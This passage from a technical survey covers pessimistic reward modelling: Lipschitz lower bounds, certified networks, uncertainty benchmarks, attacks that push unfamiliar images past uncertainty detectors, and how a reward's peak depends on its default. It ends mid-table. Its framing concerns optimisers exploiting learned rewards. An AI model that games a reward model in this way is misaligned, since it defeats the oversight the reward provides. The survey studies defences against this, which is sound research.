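For L_ρ = 1 and ten remaining steps, this is 10 if L_f = 1 but 113 if L_f = 1.5, because an early error in position can grow at every later step. The 2012 paper therefore describes the bound as very conservative where the records are sparse. Finding the best chain is a shortest-path problem whose running time grows with the square of the number of records. If the records cover the state space densely enough, CGRL provably finds an optimal sequence. In experiments, including one with a simulated robot that had to avoid a puddle, CGRL produced more cautious behaviour than methods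 that fit a function to the records.

### Wrong constants, labels and distances

If K = 0.5 in the running example, the cone from x = 1 has a height of 0.5 at x = 0, where the label is 0, so f_low overrates the worse example. The peak stays at x = 1, but f_low is no longer a lower bound on the true reward, and its ranking of new candidates is no longer guaranteed. K is too low if any two labels differ by more than K times the distance between their inputs, but no finite set of labels can establish that K is high enough, because the reward may change faster between examples. Setting K very high is safe, but it makes the bound too loose to be informative. With K = 10, an input at x = 1.2 scores −1, below both labels.

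Because f_low follows the highest cone, a single label inflated by noise can decide where the maximum is. If 1,000 outcomes are equally good and label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest label will on average be about 0.32 too high. f_low doesn't average such errors over nearby examples, as a GP with a noise term does. Noise also inflates the constant K that the labels seem to require. For example, two inputs 0.01 apart whose labels differ by 0.1 are consistent only with a K of at least 10. If the noise never exceeds ε, subtracting ε from every label restores a valid lower bound, but it lowers all scores equally, so the peak doesn't move. A better approach is to first estimate the values at a set of anchor points from the noisy data, then extend from those estimates.

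The proof holds for any distance d, even if d is useless in practice. Suppose d counts changed words, and adding "not" to the best answer lowers its true reward from 1 to 0. Then K must be at least 1 per word, and a harmless paraphrase that changes five words could score as low as −4. With a smaller K, the negated answer would score nearly as well as the original. Measuring d between learned features instead brings back the problem of feature collapse.

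### Networks with a certified constant

Computing f_low requires comparing each new input with every training example, but evaluating a neural network does not. Developers can bound the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network from above by multiplying the spectral norms of its weight matrices. Brau and colleagues note that for an ordinary trained network, this product is usually far above the true constant. The standard solution is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and multiply the final output by K.

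ReLUs are poorly suited to this. Two of them can form −|x|, which has slope ±1, if one takes x, the other takes −x, and both outputs are subtracted. But the two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Scaling both norms down to 1 turns the function into −|x|/2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activations are ReLUs or similar functions, a network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. A ReLU that is off blocks part of the gradient, and no other layer can amplify the rest to compensate. With Euclidean distance, f_low has a gradient of length K almost everywhere and bends at every peak, so these networks cannot represent it.

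Their replacement, GroupSort, sorts the numbers within small groups, which preserves the gradient's length because it only changes their order. To form −|x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the larger from the smaller and divides by √2. Both weight matrices now have norm 1.

The weight matrices must also preserve the gradient, so their singular values must equal 1. Spectral normalisation only ensures that they are at most 1. Anil and colleagues bring them to 1 by repeatedly replacing a matrix A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)). Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

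The paper tests the networks on cones in 512 dimensions, the shape f_low has around a single example. On a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, seven-layer ReLU networks reached 0.49, networks that sorted in pairs reached 0.88, and those that sorted whole layers reached 1.00. The paper also proves that networks with pairwise sorting can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, under a somewhat different limit on the weights. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives a similar result for a class of residual networks.

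Transformers are much harder to certify. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and residual connections can double the bound at every layer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) rescaled attention, replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, removed layer normalisation and capped the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

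That figure reflects the looseness of multiplying the layers' bounds together more than the network's actual behavior. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation was 160 in the constrained network and 148,480 in the baseline. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would not usefully limit a reward model's score. In simpler networks, a tight bound can reduce performance much less. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619.

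The distance used in the transformer bound is also poorly suited to comparing texts. It depends only on the position where the two texts' token vectors differ most, so replacing one word can count as much as replacing all of them.

### Subtracting a worst-case error

A certified network can still learn f(x) = x, so anyone who wants pessimism has to add it. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) starts from a simple bound on the prediction error. It assumes that the true function and the network share a known Lipschitz constant L, and that label noise never exceeds ε. If the network matches the label at the nearest training input, a distance r away, each function can change by at most Lr over that distance, so the error is at most 2Lr + ε.

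Subtracting this bound from the prediction moves the peak back to the data. The prediction is at most Lr above the label of the nearest data point, and the penalty subtracts 2Lr, so the result is at least Lr below that label. In the running example, the result beyond x = 1 is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which equals f_low.

K-DAREK aims for a tighter bound. It passes each input coordinate through its own spectrally normalised network, adds up the resulting features and feeds them to splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces. The pieces join at knots taken from the training data. The bound combines the known error at the knots, the most a spline can deviate between them, and a term that grows with distance to the nearest knots. Removing spectral normalisation raised the average bound in one test from about 10 to 2,379.

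Ataei and colleagues define distance awareness by the distance to the nearest training input, which avoids the problem with the average distance in SNGP's definition. Their measure, sampled distance-awareness (SDA), is the fraction of test inputs at which a small step directly away from the nearest training point does not reduce the uncertainty. In practice, they use knots or similar representative points instead of the full training set.

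The table gives SDA for locating faces in photographs, with each photograph reduced to 100 numbers. It also shows how often the true value fell outside the stated bounds, as a range across six regression datasets. For the probabilistic methods, these bounds were three standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

| Method | Values outside the bounds | SDA, features from pixels | SDA, features from a trained network |
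| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-DAREK, two layers | 0–0.8% | 0.945 | 0.860 |
| GP | 0.1–1.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DUE | 24–52% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SNGP | 1–65% | 0.553 | 0.497 |

K-DAREK rarely missed the true value, but GP and DUE did better on distance awareness, as measured by SDA. However, a model with the same uncertainty everywhere gets a perfect SDA of 1, because its uncertainty never falls. This may have inflated some of the GPs' scores. A GP with inducing points also scored 1.000, yet its accuracy was identical at every size from 5 to 200 features, as one would expect if it predicted the same box for every face.

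K-DAREK's coverage came partly from very wide bounds. When the researchers fitted cos(x), which stays between −1 and 1, with 1,000 examples, K-DAREK's bound averaged 2.07 either side of the prediction and always contained the true value. The GP's bound averaged 0.02 and missed the true value 36% of the time. In another test, the researchers removed all training data from the middle of a curve, where it had a hump. K-DAREK's bounds covered the hump in all five versions of this test, while SNGP and DUE missed the true value at more than half of the points in the gap. An optimiser that subtracted such wide bounds would stay very close to the knots.

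The guarantee can fail if the estimate of L is too low. On a noisy cosine curve, the true value fell outside the bound 1.5% of the time with the full estimate of L, 6.6% with half of it and 44.5% with a tenth, while the network's accuracy hardly changed. Ataei and colleagues estimate L numerically from the training data. Without noise, slopes measured between examples can't exceed the true L, so they may underestimate it.

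## Independent tests of distance awareness

Most of the detection results so far come from the methods' inventors, who also chose the datasets and ran the competing methods. Outside researchers have since run their own comparisons, in which the methods did less well. DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU all estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network with fixed weights. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) named such techniques deterministic uncertainty methods, or DUMs, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* and sorted them by two design choices.

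Deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs) differ in how they prevent feature collapse and in where their uncertainty comes from. To prevent collapse, DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU try to preserve distances between inputs, while other DUMs try to keep information about the input without regard to distance. MIR, for example, trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the features. DUQ, SNGP and DUE derive uncertainty from the output layer, while MIR and DDU use the density of the features. PostNet also uses a density, but learns it together with the rest of the network.

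### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

A detector can recognise unfamiliar images perfectly even if its uncertainty has little to do with the network's errors. Postels and colleagues therefore tested whether the uncertain predictions were the wrong ones. A lower confidence bound relies on this link, because it should subtract the most where the prediction is furthest from the truth.

Their measure starts by lining up the predictions from least to most uncertain. Let F(q) be the accuracy among the first fraction q of the line, and F_R(q) the accuracy that a random order would give. Then

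AULC = −1 + Σ_i s F(q_i) / F_R(q_i),

where s is the step between successive fractions. Dividing by the AULC of a perfect order gives the relative score, rAULC. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one, and negative if errors tend to come first. With two right and two wrong answers in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, the AULC is 0.33. A perfect order gives 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.57.

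Postels and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five severities. They also tried semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. For this they used real street photographs from Cityscapes, with the same corruptions added, and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They trained the CARLA networks on midday scenes and tested them as the sun sank below the horizon and the rain got heavier.

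The table gives the rAULC. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the baselines, runs a network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax network | 0.708 | 0.596 | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.730 |
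| Deep ensemble | 0.833 | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.766 | 0.623 | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| DUQ | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge | not tested |
| MIR | 0.697 | 0.514 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.441 | 0.339 | 0.542 | −0.038 |

SNGP did best among the DUMs. Postels and colleagues describe it as the only one that consistently beat the ordinary network, although it did marginally worse on CARLA. Ensembles and dropout were clearly better than SNGP on the CIFAR images. DUQ could not learn CIFAR-100, because its centroids became too noisy with 100 classes of only about 600 images each.

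DDU came last everywhere, and on CARLA, ranking predictions by its uncertainty was slightly worse than ranking them at random. The test puts DDU at a disadvantage because its density is only supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs, although darkness and rain did make the scenes unfamiliar. Postels and colleagues suggest that feature density predicts errors poorly because features carry a lot of information unrelated to whether the prediction is right. SNGP avoids this problem because its uncertainty comes from the predicted class probabilities.

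### Constraints, training and priors

If these methods work because they preserve distance, a stricter constraint should give better uncertainty. Postels and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits rotated in steps from 0 to 180 degrees, using networks trained with different strengths of regularisation. The correlation between regularisation strength and rAULC was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. Only MIR, which doesn't constrain distances, clearly benefited from stronger regularisation, while a stronger gradient penalty made DUQ worse. They suspect that Euclidean distance between images doesn't mean much. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' networks detected unfamiliar photographs best with no spectral bound.

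Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the components of two methods one at a time: DUE and NatPN, a relative of PostNet. NatPN uses the density of the features to set the number of imaginary observations supporting a prediction, then combines these with a fixed number of prior observations that favour no class. Far from the data, the prior observations should dominate. Charpentier helped invent NatPN, so only the DUE half of the study is fully independent.

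Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. They could improve detection on easy tasks such as MNIST, but did not significantly improve it on CIFAR-100 or medical images. They also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted data. For example, a network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits if the constraint forced it to represent colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

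The network's pretraining mattered more. With a ResNet-50 extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, DUE's average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets was 81.7 out of 100. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 90.2. Training the extractor and the uncertainty layer together also did better on most measures than freezing the extractor before training the uncertainty layer.

The choice of prior had little effect, but "prior" had a narrow meaning here. It covered three settings:

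- the weight of a term in NatPN's loss that rewards spread-out predictions
- the number of prior observations in NatPN
- the kernel in DUE, which could be RBF, Matérn or rational quadratic

All three kernels fade to zero with distance, but at ten length scales the RBF kernel has fallen to about 10⁻²² of its peak, while a rational quadratic kernel can still be at 0.02. The default prediction in NatPN stayed uniform throughout, so the finding doesn't test the choice of prior mean for a reward, which can decide where the maximum is, as Broomhead and Lowe's fitted offset of 2.84 did. Even within these limits, there was one exception, as pushing too strongly towards spread-out predictions hurt results, especially on data with little label noise.

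### Larger benchmarks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and compared them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They left DUQ out of the ImageNet comparison because it ran into memory and stability problems. One ImageNet test measured how well each method distinguished clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones. DDU was the worst of the 18 remaining methods, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method, which like DDU fits Gaussians to the features, was the best, but it had been tuned on corruptions of exactly that severity. Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one step more severe.

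Results on small images did not predict results on large ones well. On nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. This is a problem for research on DUMs, which are usually tested on CIFAR-10.

Mucsányi and colleagues also examined a standard formula that splits a model's uncertainty into a part due to ambiguous labels and a part due to limited knowledge. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that allow the split, including SNGP. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. A reward model that used such a formula to penalise unfamiliar outcomes would probably also penalise familiar ones on which human judges disagree.

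The most recent comparison is the benchmark in *probly*, which covers 23 methods. For ImageNet, the "near" unfamiliar images show objects that are outside the 1,000 training classes but easily confused with them, and the "far" ones show textures and wild species. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs. Temperature scaling divides an ordinary network's outputs by one constant. The credal wrapper uses an ensemble to produce a set of plausible probability distributions instead of an average.

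| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DUQ | not reported | not reported | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
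| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

DDU's inventors claimed that it performs about as well as an ensemble. It does on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it falls far behind on the near images, which are the harder and more interesting case. SNGP and DUQ do worse than an ordinary network in every test that includes them. SNGP may have been at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where every network started from standard pretrained weights that had been trained without a spectral bound. But the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and SNGP still did worse than an ordinary network.

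DUQ's one good result was in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. Using a single network, DUQ came close to the ensembles on CIFAR-10.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, in which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate DUQ, DDU and DUE jointly as "high" at detecting unfamiliar data, which they define as comparable to deep ensembles, and SNGP as medium to high. The evidence they list for these ratings is the DDU paper and the SNGP paper. They recommend checking such ratings against standardised benchmarks, and the benchmarks above support a lower rating. They also point out that all DUMs share a limit, because networks trained from different random starts often reach quite different solutions, and how much those solutions disagree can't be measured from a single network.

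### Typical inputs and selected ones

All these benchmarks use inputs that nobody selected for their scores, whereas an optimiser doesn't pick at random.

Suppose a method's certainty scores follow one bell curve for familiar inputs and another of the same width for unfamiliar ones. SNGP's inventors reported an AUROC of 0.96 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, which would put the two averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The highest score among 100 unfamiliar inputs is also about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, so it matches the score of a typical familiar input. The highest among 10,000 beats about 92% of familiar inputs. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but a detector that ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one 96% of the time can still fail against someone who can try a few hundred inputs.

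Picking the best of a random batch is also a weak form of search. A search that follows the gradient of the certainty score can do far better. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an example. One research team used Monte Carlo dropout to detect images altered to fool a classifier, and caught 96% of them on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. Other researchers then designed an attack to evade this detector, and 98% of their images got through, although they had to alter the images more.

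### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Few people have attacked DUMs in this way. In the most direct test, *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked DUQ, DUE, SNGP and ensembles. They took images that a model should reject as unfamiliar and slightly altered every pixel to raise the model's confidence. A model rejected an image if its confidence was below 90%.

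The table gives the share of images rejected. The first three columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, with pixel changes of up to 1.6% or 6.3% of the brightness range. The last three are for networks trained on handwritten digits and shown letters, with changes of up to 10% or 30%.

| Method | House numbers, unaltered | Altered by 1.6% | Altered by 6.3% | Letters, unaltered | Altered by 10% | Altered by 30% |
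| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 4% | 98% | 78% | 40% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 82% | 69% | 1% | 0% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 0% | 80% | 17% | 11% |
| Ensemble | 53% | 39–43% | 76% | 44% | 26% | 21% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 98% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 52% | 57% |

SNGP rejected nine in ten of the unaltered house numbers but almost none of the altered ones, even though a person would hardly notice the smaller change. This is probably because the spectral bounds that preserve accuracy are loose, so a tiny change in the pixels can still move the features a long way. DUE resisted the attack on house numbers but failed completely on letters.

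Some of the apparent robustness may come from weak attacks. An attacker allowed to make larger pixel changes can always do at least as well as before, so a rejection rate that stays level, like DUE's on house numbers, or rises, like the plain ensemble's, suggests that the search got stuck. Zeng and colleagues also attacked the ensembles with one step instead of ten, and they rescaled any scores that were not already probabilities to sum to one. For DUQ, this rescaling discards whether an input is far from every centroid, which is what DUQ measures.

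Ledda and colleagues attacked ensembles with 150 steps and reached the opposite conclusion. Deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tried, and Monte Carlo dropout was the most robust. They also attacked DUQ, using a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and altered CIFAR-100 images. Small changes quickly degraded its ability to reject the unfamiliar images, but larger changes did not destroy it entirely. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar images are hard to bring close to a centroid, but their attack on DUQ took only ten small steps, which together could add up to only about a third of the largest change allowed.

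They also explain that DUQ is an easy target because the same distance determines both its prediction and its certainty, so an attack on one is also an attack on the other. A reward model with a GP output layer has a similar weakness. Moving an input's features towards those of a highly rated training example both raises the predicted reward and lowers its variance, so subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction gives little protection.

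In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked PostNet and three other single-pass classifiers that predict a distribution over class probabilities. Attacks that aimed only to change the predicted class usually left the certainty about as high as before. In one example, the network classified a slightly altered image of a frog as a deer or a bird, with at least as much certainty. On CIFAR-10, a score for how well PostNet's certainty picks out correct predictions fell from 98.7 to 1.2 at a moderate attack strength. Much of that drop probably occurred because the attack made most predictions wrong, and this score falls with the share of correct predictions. Attacks on the uncertainty itself were a more direct test, and they made the models assign high confidence to unfamiliar data.

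These attacks differ somewhat from optimising a reward. The attackers had to stay close to a given image, whereas an optimiser can usually go anywhere in the search space. But the attackers could compute gradients through the whole model, which many optimisers cannot do. All three studies used classifiers, so they don't show how robust a network that predicts a number would be.

The ensemble with adversarial training, whose members had trained on altered images as well as ordinary ones, performed best overall in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Hein and colleagues similarly found that, with noise images, training on inputs found by a search worked better than training on random ones. In both cases, training on the kind of inputs a search would find gave only partial protection. With the larger changes, the ensemble still accepted 30% of the house numbers.

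## Where a reward that reverts to a default has its maximum

If a reward model reverts to a low enough default, its highest score can't lie arbitrarily far from the data, but it doesn't have to lie on a training example. In the running example, which can be solved exactly, the labels are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and the model is a noise-free Gaussian process with default 0, prior variance 1 and length scale 1. Its kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), is somewhat wider than the one used for the earlier curve that peaked at 1.02.

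### The peak of the mean

Let a = exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 be the kernel value between the two training inputs. Solving for the weights gives −a/(1 − a²) ≈ −0.960 for the bump at 0 and 1/(1 − a²) ≈ 1.582 for the bump at 1, so

μ(x) = 1.582 exp(−(x − 1)²/2) − 0.960 exp(−x²/2).

Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors leaves (x − 1)eˣ = x. The only solution to the right of the data is x ≈ 1.35, where the predicted reward is 1.488 − 0.386 ≈ 1.10, above both labels. The curve then falls to 0.83 at x = 2, 0.20 at x = 3 and 0.02 at x = 4, where the straight-line fit predicts 4.

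The curve overshoots because it is smooth. It passes through the label at x = 1 with a slope of 0.58, so it keeps rising for some distance before it levels off. Any smooth model whose predictions are still rising at its best example will also overshoot. An optimiser that maximises this mean therefore leaves the data, but only by about a third of a length scale.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Maximising a lower confidence bound (LCB) with penalty weight κ, instead of the mean, can move the peak onto the data. The standard deviation s(x) is zero at both examples and rises from each in a V shape. The steepness of the V at x = 1 is the standard deviation of the function's slope there. The slope has prior variance 1, which the label at x = 0 reduces to 1 − a²/(1 − a²) ≈ 0.418. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.647, so s(x) is about 0.647δ at a small distance δ from x = 1.

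A small step δ to the right therefore raises the mean by 0.582δ and the penalty by 0.647κδ. These increases are equal when κ = 0.582/0.647 ≈ 0.90. For any larger κ, the peak is exactly at x = 1, and no distant input scores higher. With κ = 0.5, the peak is at x ≈ 1.13. If the model allows for label noise, the V becomes a smooth valley, and the peak gets close to the best example without reaching it.

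A penalty on the variance behaves differently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive one in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* by imagining an adversary who can replace the model's distribution over the reward with a worse one. The adversary minimizes the expected reward plus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, lowering the mean by δ makes the KL term βδ²/(2v). The total, μ − δ + βδ²/(2v), is lowest at δ = v/β, where it equals μ − v/(2β).

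In the running example, the mean rises in proportion to the distance from x = 1, while the variance grows with the square of that distance. Very close to x = 1, the gain in the mean therefore always exceeds the penalty for variance. With a weight of 1 on the variance (β = 0.5), the peak is at x = 1.21. Heavier weights move the peak closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

A penalty can also offset slopes on irrelevant inputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the true reward depends only on the part of an answer that lies in some subspace V. Any slope that the learned reward has outside V is error, like the random slope on z. The paper subtracts from the learned reward λ times roughly the length of the part outside V. The 1,000 irrelevant coordinates with slopes of 0.01 together give a slope vector of length 0.32, so moving a distance t through them raises the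 learned reward by at most 0.32t and the penalty by λt. Any λ above 0.32 therefore removes the incentive to move.

### The default has to be low enough

If the labels are instead −1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 1, with the default still at 0, the weights become −1.102 and 0.169. The mean is positive everywhere beyond x ≈ 2.4 and peaks at about 0.01 at x ≈ 2.8, nearly two length scales from the nearest example. The model reverts to the default as designed, but both known outcomes are worse than the default, so almost any unfamiliar input scores higher than either of them.

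The location of the peak depends only on the differences between the labels and the default. Labels of −1 and −0.5 with a default of 0 put the peak in the same place as labels of 0 and 1 with a default of 2. The table keeps the labels at 0 and 1 and varies the default.

| Default | Location of the peak | Predicted reward there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| −1 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
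| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 2.02 |

Lowering the default moves the peak inward, up to a point. With a default of −10, a smooth curve has to fall steeply on both sides of the two examples, so it arches up between them. The peak is then well inside the data, but its value is far too high to trust.

The general condition is that the default must lie below the best supported reward, meaning the highest prediction at any training input. Without noise this is the highest label, y_m. Let S be the sum of the positive weights times the prior variance. At distance r from the nearest training input, the mean exceeds the default m_0 by at most S exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). At the peak it must exceed the default by at least y_m − m_0, so the peak satisfies

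r ≤ ℓ √(2 log(S / (y_m − m_0))).

In the first example, S = 1.582 and y_m − m_0 = 1, so the peak lies within 0.96 of the data. The guarantee weakens as the default approaches the highest label and no longer holds when the default reaches it.

A lower confidence bound (LCB) relaxes the condition, because an unfamiliar input scores m_0 − κσ instead of m_0. With the labels −1 and −0.5, any κ above 0.5 makes inputs far from the data score lower than x = 1, and a κ above about 1.03 puts the peak exactly at x = 1.

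With numerical labels, the usual way of preparing data satisfies the condition. De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson (2020), in *What do you Mean?*, point out that most people who use GPs for optimisation first subtract the average label. The default is then the average, which is below the highest label unless all labels are equal. They compared this default with seven others on test functions, allowing 200 evaluations per run. In five or more dimensions, the default that worked best was usually the worst value observed so far. On one ten-dimensional function it ended a median of 28 units from the optimum, against 65 for the average. The advantage disappeared on robot-pushing tasks and on the design of a pipe. In all these runs the optimiser could check each candidate against the real function, so the results show how quickly a search succeeds, not whether an unchecked peak can be trusted.

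The condition matters even for a search that seeks out uncertainty. Expected improvement, a common rule for choosing the next experiment, scores a candidate by how much it should beat the best result so far, on average, counting failures as zero. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, consider training inputs so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated. They prove that if the best label exceeds the default, the next candidate has a correlation ρ with the best input that satisfies

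ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (y_m − m_0)/σ.

If the best label is one prior standard deviation above the default, ρ is at least 0.54. For an RBF kernel, the distance is then at most 1.1 length scales. If the best label equals the default, the bound does not limit the distance.

### Preferences leave the default open

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on one. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, learn a robot's reward from such comparisons. They model the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

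Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where R is the reward, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ here sets how noisy the person's choices are. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing in this formula. A person who prefers x = 1 to x = 0 supports rewards of 0 and 1 exactly as well as rewards of −2 and −1. With a default of 0, the first pair puts the peak at 1.35 and the second puts it at 2.8.

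Preferences therefore can't establish that the default lies below the best outcome, so the prior has to. Suppose a GP with prior mean zero learns only from comparisons. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons, so at the most probable rewards f, the entries of K⁻¹f must sum to zero. This makes a weighted average of the fitted rewards equal to zero, the default. If the compared inputs are far enough apart, all the weights in that average are positive, and the best of the compared outcomes is above the default. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the average score of a network with an ordinary output layer in this way, so it makes sense to subtract the network's average score on known outcomes before choosing its default.

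Bıyık and colleagues fix the constant explicitly. They choose an arbitrary anchor point Ψ̄ in the space of trajectory features and set its reward to zero. Their kernel is

exp(−θ‖Ψ − Ψ′‖²) − exp(−θ‖Ψ − Ψ̄‖² − θ‖Ψ′ − Ψ̄‖²),

where θ sets the length scale. This is the covariance of an ordinary GP that has already observed a reward of zero at Ψ̄. They note that the anchor doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. It does affect unfamiliar trajectories, because their predicted reward also reverts to zero. The model thus rates a completely unfamiliar trajectory as exactly as good as the anchor. A mediocre anchor is a safe choice, whereas anchoring on the best trajectory seen so far would let the unfamiliar tie with it.

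Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on a robot that played a version of mini-golf with two controls, shot speed and angle. A reward that is linear in these controls always has its maximum near a corner of the robot's range, so it can't favour a target in the middle. Ten people each answered 15 comparisons per method, then rated the shot that each learned reward scored highest. The GP's shots averaged 6.9 out of 9, and the linear model's averaged 3.4. With only two inputs and a small, known range, there was little unfamiliar space where the learned reward could peak.

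For chatbots, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't affect the comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fixes each prompt's constant by setting the average reward of its recorded answers to zero. It estimates this average separately for each model in an ensemble, using comparisons held out from that model's training, before taking the lowest reward across the ensemble. If the averages weren't set to zero, a model could give the lowest reward only because its constant was lowest.

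Worst-case planning generally needs such a reference point. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Their robot samples many reward functions that agree with this evidence and plans for the worst of them. If all of an action's features are zero, every sampled function gives it a reward of zero. The robot then chooses that action unless another has a positive reward under every sampled function, even though the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. They compared three remedies, which measure rewards relative to the starting state, typical behaviour in training, or the other available trajectories. Using typical behaviour worked best in their tests, where the test environments resembled the training ones.

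### A ceiling does not locate the peak

Limiting how high a reward can go is easier than controlling where it is highest. Layer normalisation puts an upper limit on the reward, but the input that reaches that limit may be far from the data. The centroid theorem for RBF-DQN uses a centroid to locate the maximum, but training may have put that centroid anywhere.

With a GP output layer g on a feature extractor h, the reward is g(h(x)), and everything above applies to the features rather than the input. The peak of g is near the features of a good training example, but every input that h maps to this peak maximises the reward, however unrealistic the input is. An LCB can't separate these inputs, because they also have the same variance.

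When a network has far fewer features than input dimensions, as DUE's does, the set of tied inputs can be very large, and realistic images are only a small part of it. Starting gradient ascent from a real photograph gives some protection against ending at an unrealistic image, because the gradient points only in directions to which the features respond. If the search starts from noise, nothing steers it toward a recognisable image.

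Hand-designed features remove some ties but not all of them. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) learned rewards for simulated driving from sixteen 13-second demonstrations of each style. The reward was the mean of a GP over features such as speed, position in the lane and position relative to other cars. For a tailgating driver, the learned reward was high just behind other cars anywhere on the road, as intended. But a pedestrian wouldn't change any of these features, so a trajectory through a pedestrian would tie with the same trajectory on an empty road. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method relies on its features to generalise to unfamiliar states. They also let the designer add a linear function of some features to the GP. That part doesn't revert, so the reward can again follow a straight line far from the demonstrations.

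### The choice of length scale

The distance at which a reward reverts is proportional to the length scale ℓ, and in high dimensions there may be no good value for it. Repeating the first calculation for a general ℓ puts the peak at the solution of

(x − 1) exp(x/ℓ²) = x.

The last column of the table gives the smallest κ that moves the peak of the LCB to x = 1.

| Length scale | Location of the peak | Predicted reward there | κ needed |
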